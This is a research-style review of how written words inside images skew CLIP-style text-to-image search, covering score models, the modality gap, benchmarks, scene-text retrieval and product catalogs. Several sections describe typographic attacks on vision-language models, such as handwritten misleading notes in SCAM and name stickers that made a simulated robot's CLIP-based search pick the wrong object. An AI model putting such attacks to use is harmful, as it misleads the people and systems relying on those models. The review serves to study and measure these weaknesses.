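$Q(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Trial and error gives $t\approx 0.3069$.

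| | Violin photographs | Word-only images |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the gallery | 500 | 50 |
| Standard deviations from the mean to $t$ | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| Share scoring above $t$ | 0.69% | 13.0% |
| Expected number in the top ten | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Word-only images make up 9% of the two groups but six or seven of the top ten results. The first result is a word-only image about four times in five.

The mixture changes steadily with the score. At any score $s$, the ratio of word-only images to photographs is

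$$\frac{50}{500}\exp\!\left(\frac{0.02\,(s-0.28)}{0.015^2}\right)$$

At a similarity of around 0.27, where most of the photographs are, there is one word-only image for every 24 photographs. Each further 0.01 multiplies the ratio of word-only images to photographs by about 2.4. The two groups are equally common near 0.306, and at 0.32 word-only images outnumber photographs by more than three to one. Because a search shows the highest-scoring images first, almost all of its top results would be word-only images, even though a random sample of the gallery would contain few of them.

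A difference of one or two hundredths in the average decides the outcome:

| Mean score of the word-only images | Expected number in the top ten |
|---|---|
| 0.27 (same as the photographs) | 0.9 |
| 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.29 | 6.5 |
| 0.30 | 9.1 |

The ranking also depends on how widely the photographs' scores vary. If their standard deviation were 0.020 instead of 0.015, more photographs would reach high scores, and word-only images with a mean of 0.29 would take only about three places. Real violin photographs vary in angle, lighting and size, so their scores may well spread more widely than those of 50 similar pictures of a word.

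Some evidence supports the bell curves. Rigoll and colleagues modelled each query's scores as the sum of two bell curves, one for matching photographs and one for non-matching photographs. This worked for all four weather and night queries, but they had to use a single curve for "traffic light". A curve that fits thousands of scores well can still fit the ten highest poorly.

### What should make the effect larger or smaller

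The same 50 word-only images would take two or three of the top ten places if the invented gallery had 5,000 violin photographs instead of 500, and nine if it had only 50. The shortcut should therefore do most harm in small collections and for rare subjects, where there are fewer competing photographs.

A written word should also do more harm when the right photographs are hard to recognise. In Rigoll and colleagues' search for "rain", a third of the photographs above the best cut-off belonged to other categories, compared with 4% for "fog". When matching photographs barely outscore the others, an image containing the word needs only a small gain in similarity to outrank the matching ones.

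An image of a written word should have less of an advantage when the query is longer. An image displaying "violin" contains the whole of a one-word query, but only one of the ten words in "an elderly man playing a violin outside a railway station". A photograph of that scene can also match the man and the station. CLIP's handling of captions supports this expectation. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) compares images with their captions and with the same captions in scrambled order, and CLIP has trouble telling the original captions from the scrambled ones unless a learned matrix adjusts the text vectors. If each word counts more or less separately, one written word can match only part of a long query.

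Short queries can also lower the photographs' own scores. Sebastian and colleagues cite earlier work on text-to-image search in which Recall@1 fell fivefold when the queries changed from captions to concepts, and the most general concepts were the hardest to find. The queries also differed in abstraction and style, so length alone may not explain the drop.

A sign that repeated an entire long query might regain the advantage. Few studies have tested this. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), for example, uses only single words and leaves longer text to future work.

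A word should count for less when the image also shows something else. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports another Stroop test of CLIP. On a white background, CLIP chose the written colour instead of the ink colour for 81.1% of images. On a coloured background, it chose the written colour for 59.5% and the background colour for 38%. The test measured classification, not search ranking, but the result fits the expectation that an image of a word alone will outscore an image of a labelled shoe.

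**Size and legibility.** These measurements also come from classification and question answering. Across the 99 models in *SCAM*, average accuracy fell as the note beside the object took up more of the photograph. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) varied the size and opacity of the lettering and tested LLaVA-v1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder to answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy fell from 73.7% with a 3-pixel font to 35.3% with a 15-pixel font. Fainter lettering reduced accuracy less, and at 20% opacity accuracy was 66.3%.

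Printed words seem to mislead the models more than handwritten ones. When *SCAM* replaced the handwritten words with the same words in a printed font, the average loss of accuracy rose from 26 to 36 percentage points. Larger lettering didn't usually mean a higher score in Lin and colleagues' web images, but the images' captions and contents also varied, which could have hidden an effect of size.

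CLIP shrinks every image before encoding it, often to 224 pixels on a side, so a small price tag may become unreadable. A model with 32-pixel patches divides an image of that size into 49 pieces, while one with 16-pixel patches divides it into 196 and preserves finer detail. Among the models trained on LAION-2B that *SCAM* tested, ViT-B with 32-pixel patches named the object correctly in 74.7% of the labelled photographs, and ViT-B with 16-pixel patches in 69.2%. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was correct on 40.1% at its standard resolution and 33.9% in the version that takes 336-pixel images. Both comparisons suggest that finer detail makes a model easier to mislead with writing, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

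In a search for the German word "Geige", an image of the written English word "violin" should gain less similarity because its spelling no longer matches the query. An image of the written word "Geige" could still benefit. This is only an expectation, since *SCAM* covers only English. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) lists foreign words among its early probes of CLIP, but that doesn't settle how they affect a search.

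### The modality gap

Some search engines hold text documents alongside images, and then a much larger difference in scores comes into play. CLIP puts text embeddings in one region of the shared space and image embeddings in another, a separation known as the modality gap. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports cosines of 0.70 to 0.90 between one text prompt and another, and a steep drop between prompts and images. A common measure of the gap, given in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

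$$\Delta_{\text{gap}}=\left\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{t}_i\right\rVert$$

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), some trace it to the random initialization of the two encoders, which puts their outputs in separate narrow cones before training begins, and to how training proceeds from there. Others have found experimental evidence against initialization as the cause.

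The contrastive loss at least gives training little reason to remove a uniform gap. Suppose the gap changes every image-text score by the same amount $c$. As Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, point out for losses of this kind, the change cancels:

$$\frac{e^{(s_{ii}+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_{ij}+c)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

A uniform gap between image and text embeddings cancels out in image search too. If every image in the gallery loses the same amount of similarity to the query, their order stays the same, so such a gap can't explain why a picture of the word "violin" ranks above a photograph of a violin. The gap could explain this only if word-only images lie closer to the text region than photographs do. That is conceivable, since *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference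 between the average image and text embeddings accounts for most of the separation but not all of it.

### Irrelevant text above relevant images

In a mixed collection the offset no longer cancels, because it doesn't lower the scores of text documents. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CLIP ViT-L/14. For the query "A woman in a room with a cat", a description of a hot dog on a paper plate came third, with a score of 0.44. The right document, a photograph combined with a description, wasn't among the first five, but it came first after the researchers subtracted each region's average from the embeddings.

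Sun and colleagues measured the same problem in collections of charts and slides. They added either irrelevant Wikipedia passages or the same number of irrelevant images to a gallery of images. The added images made retrieval modestly worse, and the passages made it much worse. When the right document was an image, an irrelevant text outscored it for nearly every query with both CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP 2. Newer retrieval models built on large vision-language models did better but still had the problem. With two of them, irrelevant text outscored the right document for about 53% of queries when that document was an image, compared with 13–19% when it was text.

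Li and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap, while Sun and colleagues argue that the models are biased toward text beyond what the geometric gap explains, because irrelevant text often still ranked above the right image after they subtracted the averages. The two explanations may differ less than they seem to if the gap is more than a difference between averages.

Neither result shows an image of a word ranking above a photograph. The irrelevant documents that ranked higher had gone through the text encoder, so their embeddings were already on the query's side of the gap between text and image embeddings. A picture of a word goes through the image encoder, as a photograph does, so it doesn't have that advantage.

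Li and colleagues' screenshot experiment comes closer. They took collections of medical and scientific texts, replaced a growing share of the documents with screenshots of their text, and searched the collections with typed queries. They graded the results by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. A query with only one relevant document scores 1 if that document ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks third, and 0 if it falls outside the first ten.

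| Share of documents stored as screenshots | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.02 |
| All | 0.36 |

At 99%, only about 36 documents in the smaller collection were still text, yet they dominated the top results whatever they were about, outranking screenshots full of relevant words. Writing in a picture therefore doesn't carry it across the gap. Sun and colleagues' charts and slides, which also contain plenty of writing, ranked below text too. The scores for bare words are consistent with this. They average 0.317, well below the 0.44 that the hot dog got for a query about a woman and a cat, although the two figures come from different versions of CLIP.

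The last row of the table is more relevant to image search. Every document was stored as a picture, so the offset cancelled, and CLIP found the right documents more often than when it searched the original text. This is text-to-image search in which the ranking depended on writing inside the images. But, as in Materzyńska and colleagues' search for pictures of words, no photographs of things competed with the pictures of writing.

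## What retrieval benchmarks show

No published study appears to have added word-only images to a gallery, searched it with text queries and reported how Recall@k changed. Apart from isolated cases such as "blue mood", the benchmark evidence on the query-word shortcut comes from tests that researchers designed for other purposes. Several of these tests are real text-to-image searches, but in some of them hardly any image displays the query's words, and in others the searcher wants the image that displays them.

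### Why COCO and Flickr30k can hide the shortcut

In MS COCO and Flickr30k, each query is a caption that somebody wrote for one photograph in the gallery, and only that photograph counts as correct.

The queries in these benchmarks are captions that describe whole scenes, so a single written word can match them only in part. The benchmarks include no one-word queries such as "violin", and their galleries consist of ordinary photographs.

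If one query in a hundred has a wrong image that displays the query's words and could plausibly outrank the correct image, a search engine that makes this error every time loses at most one percentage point of Recall@1. Two models can easily differ by more than that for unrelated reasons, so a researcher comparing their scores would not notice these errors.

The photographs do contain some writing. Tokura and colleagues mention that RefText, a collection in which people identify objects by the text on them, took some of its pictures from COCO. In a caption benchmark, though, such writing is more likely to help than to mislead. If a caption mentions a Samsung phone and the right photograph shows the name, a model can match them by reading the name, and the match counts as correct. *StacMR* (2020) shows searches in which text in the scene helps to pick out the right image. Its dataset includes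 a subset in which every caption shares at least one word with the writing in its photograph. A high score on that subset can't show whether a model would also rank a wrong image with the right word on it above the correct image.

*Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) points out that a Flickr30k caption written for one photograph may describe another equally well, so some misses aren't really errors.

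### Harder distractors, chosen for other reasons

Some researchers have made the galleries harder. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* tests text-to-image search on Flickr30k with 25 candidates per query, and picks wrong candidates whose captions are close in meaning to the correct caption. For a query about a violinist, that method would tend to add photographs of other musicians rather than a picture of the word "violinist".

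*FORB* (2023), a benchmark for finding flat objects such as posters, logos and packaging, includes distractors with the same text as the right image and describes them as a challenge for text-sensitive methods such as CLIP. It comes closest to the missing gallery. But its queries are images, so a distractor with matching text directly resembles the query image, and the benchmark never compares a typed word with an image.

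Enlarging a gallery with random images would be an inefficient way to expose the problem. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) studies searches whose query combines a picture with text. Its 750,000 curated distractors made the task harder than tens of millions of random images from LAION did. More than half of LAION's images contain writing, but only a tiny fraction would display the words of any particular query. A benchmark for this problem would need distractors selected because they display the query's words.

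### Learning to read helps one benchmark and hurts another

Lin and colleagues test the shortcut more directly by changing the model instead of the gallery. They pre-trained BLIP, an image-text model, on different sets of three million image-text pairs from the web, then fine-tuned each version and tested it on text-to-image retrieval. They used two datasets: COCO, which they treat as requiring only visual recognition, and TextCaps, whose captions require reading the text in the photographs.

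| Three million pre-training pairs | COCO Recall@1 | TextCaps Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 48.9% | 56.3% |
| No writing in any image | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| Writing in every image | 42.9% | 70.1% |
| Writing in every image, but no word shared with the caption | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| All caption words visible in the image | 33.6% | 61.8% |
| Captions most dominated by visible text | 24.2% | 58.4% |

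Pre-training only on images with writing lowers the COCO score by six points and raises the TextCaps score by almost fourteen. As in the earlier ImageNet results, writing in the images does little harm when the captions don't repeat it. BLIP trained on such pairs does about as well on COCO as the version trained on random pairs, though far worse on TextCaps.

For the last row, Lin and colleagues kept only pairs whose CLIP score fell by at least 0.3 when they painted out the words shared with the caption. These pairs had scored 0.380 on average, so an average of no more than 0.08 remained, and by CLIP's measure the pictures had almost nothing else in common with their captions. Pre-training on them halves Recall@1 on COCO. It also gives a lower TextCaps score than pre-training on all kinds of images with writing, so past a certain point, selecting for shared words lowers both scores. A caption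 that requires reading usually mentions objects as well, and a model that has learned little about objects will match it poorly.

CLIP models trained on random web image-text pairs score reasonably well on both COCO and TextCaps. Removing every image that contains writing from the training data raises the COCO score by one point but lowers the TextCaps score by more than 24, a poor trade-off for a search engine whose users sometimes look for products or signs.

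In its usual retrieval set-up, BLIP uses a second network to process the query and the top-ranked images together and reorder them, so it is not a plain dual encoder. Fine-tuning also let every version adapt to the test, and the gaps might have been larger without it. Lin and colleagues' own CLIP models, which are dual encoders and had no fine-tuning, also did worse on general retrieval tests when their training images contained writing. With twelve million training pairs and a ViT-B encoder, the average retrieval score was 0.299 for random pairs, 0.318 for pairs whose images had no writing and 0.172 for pairs whose images all contained writing.

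The COCO column doesn't measure the shortcut, because few COCO images could rank first by displaying the query. The fall from 48.9% to 24.2% therefore mostly means that the model has become worse at recognising what photographs show. Poor recognition should make the shortcut more harmful, but nobody has tested this by adding pictures of words to COCO.

### When the searcher wants the word

Scene text retrieval is the task of finding images that contain a given written string. A search for "house" should return images such as a sign with that word on it, not a photograph of a house. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Focus, Distinguish, and Prompt* that CLIP can make the opposite error here, returning the object instead of the word, but they don't say how often.

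The "house" error in this text-to-image search shows that CLIP does not always rank the word above the thing, even though it did in the "violin" error. CLIP uses one score for both kinds of match, so either can rank higher.

Systems built to find images containing a given word usually make different mistakes from CLIP, which can return a picture with no letters in it. *Single Shot Scene Text Retrieval* (2018) describes a search for the brand name "castrol" with a model that predates CLIP. Nine of the top ten images contained the word, and the other contained the similarly spelled "castel".

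Researchers grade scene text retrieval by mean average precision, or mAP. For one query with $R$ correct images in a gallery of $n$, average precision is

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(k)\,r_k$$

where $r_k$ is 1 if the image at rank $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ is the share of correct images among the first $k$. Suppose the gallery holds two signs reading "house". If they take the first two places, the average precision is 1. If two photographs of houses push the second sign down to fourth place, it is $(1+\tfrac{2}{4})/2=0.75$. The mAP is the mean over all queries.

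Zeng and colleagues tested unmodified CLIP models on three image collections. IIIT-STR has 10,000 images and 50 queries, SVT has 249 street scenes and 427 queries, and Total-Text has 300 images, many with curved lettering, and 60 queries. They then built a modified system called FDP. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later introduced another, CAYN, in *CLIP is Almost All You Need*. CAYN uses no OCR and no separate step for locating text.

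| System | IIIT-STR | SVT | Total-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x16, unmodified | 53.0 | 76.6 | 43.5 |
| The same CLIP with larger images and the query in quotation marks | 64.0 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| Best earlier system in Zeng and colleagues' comparison | 77.4 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| FDP, largest version | 89.5 | 89.6 | 79.2 |
| FDP, largest version, with each image also split into quarters | 91.5 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
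| CAYN, largest version | 89.5 | 92.5 | 86.0 |

FDP keeps CLIP's pre-trained encoders frozen and adds a small network that estimates where the writing is and makes the image encoder weight those areas more heavily. It then mixes in the embedding of the phrase "scene text" to bring out the features CLIP learned for lettering. It puts a few learned vectors in front of the query word and ranks the images by cosine similarity. During training, it also compares each image with five words spelled almost like the correct one.

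Most of FDP's improvement on IIIT-STR came from larger input images and training on the task. The smallest FDP model starts from a CLIP that scores 52.9. Those two changes raised the score to 75.7 without any of FDP's special parts, and the full system reached 81.8. The step meant to stop CLIP from returning a picture of a house when the search is for the word "house" added only about half a point. Either the training had already fixed most such errors, or they were never the main reason for CLIP's low score. Small, unreadable lettering would also lower it.

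CAYN also enlarges the images. It trains a small adapter that helps CLIP keep track of positions in the larger images, and ranks the gallery by cosine similarity. It then compares the query with individual patches of the top 32 images and adds a second score for how well they match. Qin and colleagues trained about 450,000 parameters in the largest version, compared with more than 20 million for each version of FDP.

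Qin and colleagues also tried different wordings of the query on a smaller CLIP model, RN50, without any training. On SVT, the bare word gave an mAP of 65.6, and the same word in quotation marks gave 72.8. Putting "scene text" in front of it lowered the score to 49.1. Adding quotation marks can therefore move CLIP somewhat towards the written word, while describing the task explicitly can move it away. All their searches were for writing, and they didn't test a wording meant to favour the thing over the word.

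IIIT-STR is the most relevant of the three collections because many of its images contain no writing. The largest of the three unmodified CLIP models scored 76.6 on SVT, compared with 65.1 for the smallest, but both scored about 53 on IIIT-STR. The larger models may read better but still return pictures of the thing a word names. But the collections also differ in size and in their queries, and an mAP score doesn't indicate what the wrong images showed.

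CLIP's knowledge of what words mean seems to affect how well it reads them. Zeng and colleagues sorted 500 common words by their text embeddings and got two groups, roughly content words such as "coffee" and function words such as "with". On SVT, all three unmodified CLIP models found content words much more reliably than function words. One possible explanation is that a sign reading "coffee" often hangs near coffee, so the rest of the image also helps CLIP match the word, while nothing in a street scene looks like "with".

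### Finding labelled objects

Unlike scene text retrieval, Tokura and colleagues' STARE handles requests where the user wants the object as well as the word. They made two benchmarks for it. GoGetIt has 3,657 images and 27,280 queries. Most of the queries come from RefText, and 129 annotators wrote the other 3,957 as full instructions to a robot, such as a request for the red container of Sun-Maid raisins on the kitchen counter. TextCaps-test has 105 images and 400 new instructions. They added it because some of the models they compared might have seen RefText's pictures during training.

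The evaluation also includes LTRRIE, an older collection of indoor scenes, to test searches that don't depend on writing. The table gives Recall@10 for all the datasets. The CLIP model is ViT-L/14.

| Model | GoGetIt, RefText queries | GoGetIt, new instructions | TextCaps-test | LTRRIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.8% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 71.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 74.1% | 83.9% | 90.1% | 72.3% |
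| Meta CLIP 2 | 78.1% | 84.6% | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| STARE | 94.4% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 86.6% |
| STARE without its bonus for matching names | 85.0% | 85.9% | 89.5% | 85.1% |
| STARE without any OCR | 79.7% | 82.3% | 84.8% | 81.9% |

Explicit OCR accounts for most of STARE's lead on searches that involve labels. Without it, STARE does slightly worse than Meta CLIP 2 on the new instructions and clearly worse on TextCaps-test. The bonus for matching names adds six to nine points on the three sets with writing and 1.5 points on LTRRIE.

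CLIP evidently recognizes text too poorly to replace OCR for finding a particular product. In the search for raisins, Meta CLIP 2's top five results were all unrelated images, while STARE ranked the right one first. This is consistent with the shortcut, because a large, clear "violin" can mislead a model that can't recognize a brand name on a small box at the back of a kitchen.

The high percentages need some caution because TextCaps-test has only 105 images. If a query has one right answer, ten images picked at random would include it about 9.5% of the time, so Recall@10 is a generous measure. The annotators also saw the text in each picture while writing the new instructions, which probably encouraged them to mention it.

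These benchmarks can't detect an engine that takes the shortcut of matching written words, because doing so usually gives the right result. They do show what a search engine would lose if someone fixed the "violin" problem by making it ignore writing. Meta CLIP 2's lead over CLIP doesn't show that it is better at reading text, because the lead is larger on LTRRIE, where reading matters least, than on any of the sets with labels.

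### From classification errors to search errors

*SCAM*, the largest set of photographs with misleading labels, tests classification. Nine people with nine different phones photographed objects beside handwritten notes, producing 1,162 pictures with 660 kinds of object and 206 misleading words or phrases. A clock might stand next to a note reading "taxi". For each picture, the researchers also made a clean version, in which they covered the writing with the colour of the note, and a synthetic version, in which they added the same words back in a printed font.

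For each picture, a model chose between two labels, the name of the object and the words on the note. Across 99 models, accuracy was an average of 26 percentage points lower on the pictures with handwritten notes than on the clean ones. Secondary accounts sometimes give this drop as "26%", which readers could take to mean that accuracy fell by about a quarter of its starting value.

The three versions make the cause unusually clear because the object, lighting and note stay the same and only the writing changes. They also show that researchers can reasonably use digital lettering in place of handwriting. Among models with more than 90% accuracy on the clean pictures, handwriting misled the average model on about 359 photographs. Digital lettering misled it on about 341 of those and roughly 154 others.

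These results can't be converted into an error rate for search, because classification compares labels for one picture, while search compares pictures for one query. *SCAM* compares the clock's score for "taxi" with its score for "clock", but a search for taxis uses only the "taxi" scores. The clock ranks first if it scores higher than every taxi photograph, and *SCAM* doesn't test that.

Which image ranks first in a search depends partly on how many images of each kind are in the collection, so comparing pairs of images wouldn't be enough to explain the ranking. Suppose word-only images and photographs have the same distribution of scores for a query, so that each kind scores higher in half of all pairs. In a collection of one word-only image and ten photographs, the word-only image ranks first about 9% of the time. With a hundred word-only images and the same ten photographs, the same model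 ranks a word-only image first 91% of the time.

Iranmanesh and Liu provide indirect evidence that is a little closer to search, because their model compares a fixed name with many views of objects. A robot searched a simulated home for an object such as a cup, and the researchers placed stickers with the object's name elsewhere. Whenever a view scored above a set threshold for the name, CLIP overruled the robot's ordinary object detector. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, which the researchers had selected from 1,199 so that they could attribute the robot's failures to the stickers. The wrong object only had to pass the threshold, whereas in a ranked search it would also have had to outscore the real cup.

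### What a direct test would look like

A direct test could be fairly small. For each query, say "violin", it needs three matched sets of images:

- photographs of violins with no writing (thing-only)
- pictures that display "violin" without showing one, on blank backgrounds and on unrelated objects (word-only)
- the same violin photographs with the word added (thing-with-word).

The main measure would be how often a word-only image beats every true one. With $Q$ as the set of queries, $W_q$ as the word-only images for query $q$, $T_q$ as the true images and $s$ as the similarity score,

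$$E=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{w\in W_q}s(q,w)>\max_{p\in T_q}s(q,p)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the best word-only image outscores the best true image and 0 otherwise, so $E$ is the share of queries on which the engine fails. $E$ depends heavily on the number of competing images, so anyone reporting it would also have to give the sizes of $W_q$ and $T_q$, and preferably repeat the test with several sizes.

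A word-only image could also win for some reason other than its word. A brown, curved shoe might look slightly like a violin, or CLIP might give unusually high scores to anything on a plain background. Control images, like those that Gjølbye and colleagues made, have a scrambled texture in place of the letters. Repeating the search with these instead of the word-only images gives a second error rate to compare with the first. In an invented example, the engine fails on 46 of 200 queries (23%) with readable words and on 6 (3%) with scrambled ones. The writing accounts for the difference of 20 points, and the 23% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

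The labelled violins allow a further check. In the additive model from the previous section, a word-only image $w$ beats a labelled violin $p$ when

$$v_w+g_w>v_p+g_p$$

If the word adds about as much to the score of a labelled violin photograph as to that of a word-only image, the photograph should rank higher because it also shows a violin. If word-only images still came first, either the word would be adding less to a picture that already shows the thing, or the model would be bad at recognising violins. Comparing each photograph with its own labelled copy would show which explanation is right. It makes sense to score this round separately, because mixing labelled violins into $T_q$ would make the engine look safer than it is in a gallery of ordinary photographs.

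The choice of violin photographs could bias the result. If the testers used CLIP to find them, they would mostly collect photographs that CLIP scores highly, and the word-only images would be less likely to outrank them than in a real gallery. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* checked for a related bias, because it used CLIP ViT-L/14 to find its distractors. It found that this did not put the same model at a disadvantage.

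*SCAM* already provides much of the material for a retrieval test. Its photograph of a clock with a "taxi" note contains the word but no taxi, and the clean version of the same photograph can serve as a control. A tester would mainly need to add photographs of taxis and of the other things named on the notes. The same images could then be ranked for longer queries, from "taxi" to "a photo of a taxi" to a full COCO caption, to measure how quickly a single written word's effect on the ranking weakens as the query grows.

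## What product catalogs show

Product catalogs are full of images that contain text. Shoes often have the maker's name on them, food packages name their contents, and basketball cards name the player and team. This writing helps shoppers tell similar products apart. Sellers also add text to the photographs themselves, such as prices, coupons and the word "sale".

Researchers have measured how such writing affects product matching, but mostly in searches that start from a picture rather than typed words. Their results show how far visible words can move a product's embedding, but provide much less evidence of how often a false word in a picture puts the wrong product first in a typed search.

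### Writing on products and packages

Counts of how many product images contain writing are hard to find, but *MultiModal Code-Switching* (2026) gives a rough comparison from general training images. For the paper, Gemini 3 Pro examined 500 random cut-outs of objects from each of several image collections, and between 10.0% and 30.8% contained legible text. The share is probably higher for packaged goods.

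Some of the writing on product packages is hard to read. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (2026) cites a test of four OCR systems on South African food packages, in which the main difficulties were crowded layouts, several languages, glare, curved surfaces and small print.

Two products may differ only in their small print. Maminta and Atienza (2026), in *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, gave 190 models photographs of groceries and had each model rank 409 written product descriptions. The best model, a large SigLIP 2, ranked the right description in the top five for 94.5% of photographs but first for only 77.0%. In one example, the photograph showed a red can of chicken corn chowder, but the description of a red can of chicken and dumplings ranked first. The other three descriptions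 in the top five were also of soups in red packaging.

Like classification, this task matches different texts against one photograph, but it still suggests that embeddings capture a package's colour and general type better than the few words that identify its flavour.

### Printing titles on product photographs

Jenq and Shen, two researchers at the financial data company PitchBook, reversed the typographic attack in *Turning Adversaries into Allies* (2025). They printed each product's correct title across its photograph and tested whether this made matching more accurate. They published a version in 2026 as *Enhancing Multimodal Product Retrieval in E-Commerce by Reversing Typographic Attacks*.

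The data came from a large, unnamed online marketplace. Each query was a product's photograph and text, and the task was to find the one matching product that human annotators had identified.

| Category | Queries | Products to search |
|---|---|---|
| Sneakers | 1,986 | 139,567 |
| Handbags | 2,000 | 48,075 |
| NBA trading cards | 1,127 | 400,683 |

When a product's text was too long for the text encoder, a language model condensed it to the length of a title. A short program then drew the title across the middle of the image in the largest font that fitted within 90% of the image's width, up to a font size of one sixth of that width. It did this to both the query and product photographs. Shoppers would never see the altered pictures, because the system would use them only to compute embeddings.

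The table shows how often the right product came first when the models compared only photographs, before and after the program added the titles. None of the models had any extra training for the task.

| Model | Sneakers | Handbags | Trading cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.9% → 27.9% | 4.5% → 8.1% | 16.2% → 20.9% |
| Perception Encoder | 52.7% → 71.8% | 8.7% → 18.2% | 46.9% → 54.8% |
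| SigLIP | 45.5% → 75.2% | 12.5% → 29.1% | 55.9% → 67.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.0% → 66.4% | 12.5% → 23.9% | 47.5% → 59.5% |
| DINOv2 | 3.6% → 3.5% | 6.5% → 7.0% | 27.6% → 29.6% |
| DINOv3 | 16.2% → 17.5% | 8.9% → 7.5% | 39.8% → 41.0% |

With titles, all four models trained on images with text improved in every category. SigLIP gained almost 30 percentage points on sneakers. The two DINO models, which learned from images alone, barely changed. DINOv2 found the right sneaker for about 71 queries without titles and 70 with them.

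The DINO results suggest that the gains depend on what the other models learned from captions. If a query and its matching product have similar titles, printing them puts similar-looking strips of letters in both photographs, and a model might match the strips without reading them. If that explained the gains, DINOv2 should have improved too, but it didn't on sneakers. The comparison isn't perfect, because DINOv2 was so poor at matching sneakers that a small benefit might not have changed which product came first.

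The models matched the trading cards fairly well without added titles, even though this was the largest collection. The cards already display names, but much of their advantage probably comes from their distinctive pictures. DINOv2, which gained little from printed titles, also did far better on cards than on sneakers or handbags.

### How well the models read a title

Jenq and Shen also tested the ordinary way of using a title, which is to run it through the text encoder and add the result to the photograph's embedding. This makes it possible to estimate how much of a title's value survives when the title is only visible in the picture:

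$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{printed}}-A_{\text{plain}}}{A_{\text{plain+text}}-A_{\text{plain}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{plain}}$ is top-1 accuracy with plain photographs, $A_{\text{printed}}$ is accuracy with titles printed on the photographs, and $A_{\text{plain+text}}$ is accuracy with plain photographs plus the titles' text embeddings. On sneakers, the share is 13% for CLIP, 69% for Perception Encoder and 95% for SigLIP. For SigLIP, printing the title on the photograph improved accuracy almost as much as adding the title's text embedding.

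This is consistent with SigLIP's resistance to the misleading notes in *SCAM*, because here the title and the photograph agree. Perception Encoder's gains are good evidence that it also recognizes text in images.

CLIP's gain may have been small partly because long titles were hard to read at its resolution. CLIP ViT-L/14 normally takes images 224 pixels wide, while the SigLIP version in this test takes 384. A 60-character title spread over 90% of the width would have about 3.4 pixels per character for CLIP and 5.8 for SigLIP. CLIP's six-point gain on sneakers therefore doesn't show that it pays little attention to writing. A single large word would be easier to read. Higher resolution doesn't always help with products, though. In Maminta and Atienza's grocery test, CLIP ViT-L/14 was right 56.8% of the time at 224 pixels and 56.1% at 336.

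Printing the title helped less when the system already had the title's text embedding. When Jenq and Shen added the image and text embeddings together, printing the title raised top-1 accuracy for CLIP, Perception Encoder and SigLIP by 0.9 to 5.3 points. There were exceptions, although they describe the improvement as consistent. When they joined CLIP's two embeddings end to end instead of adding them, printing titles on the sneakers lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 68.8%.

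### Size, colour and position

Jenq and Shen varied the lettering on the sneakers and handbags, using four font sizes (25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the largest that fitted), five colours, and positions at the top, middle and bottom.

Font size mattered most. When a strong model such as SigLIP compared photographs alone, its accuracy varied by as much as 15 points across font sizes, and larger, more visible text generally worked better. The differences were much smaller when the system also had the title's text embedding, perhaps because the embedding supplied the words when the printed text was too small to read.

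These results agree with the classification tests in which larger misleading text lowered accuracy more. They are also easier to interpret than Lin and colleagues' comparison of different web images, because Jenq and Shen changed the lettering on the same products.

Colour and position made little difference to most models. CLIP did better with the title in the middle, possibly because its usual preparation step keeps only the central square of an image, which can cut off writing at the top or bottom of a tall photograph. Jenq and Shen recommend black text in the middle at the largest size that fits.

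This suggests that in a typed search, a word across the middle of a product photograph should affect the ranking more than a small logo in a corner. But the experiments measured how often the right product came first, not how much any one image's score rose.

### SigLIP 2's odd results

For most models, adding the title's text embedding to a plain photograph's embedding helped a lot. With SigLIP 2, it raised top-1 accuracy on sneakers from 43.0% to 64.4%, but lowered it on handbags from 12.5% to 7.6% and on trading cards from 47.5% to 22.1%. In all three categories, SigLIP 2 reached its highest top-1 accuracy with the title printed on the photograph and no text embedding added.

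Jenq and Shen suggest that two additions to SigLIP 2's training, self-distillation and masked prediction, may have changed how its text and image embeddings line up. They say they have no definite evidence for this.

Other product tests make a general fault in SigLIP 2 less likely. It was the best of Maminta and Atienza's 190 models at matching grocery photographs to descriptions, which requires a photograph and its description to have similar embeddings. Gupta, Mohapatra and colleagues averaged SigLIP 2's image and text embeddings, without training the model further, while developing Walmart's visual search (*Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale*, 2026). For both home goods and clothes, this worked better than FashionCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to fashion, on queries for products similar to a picture.

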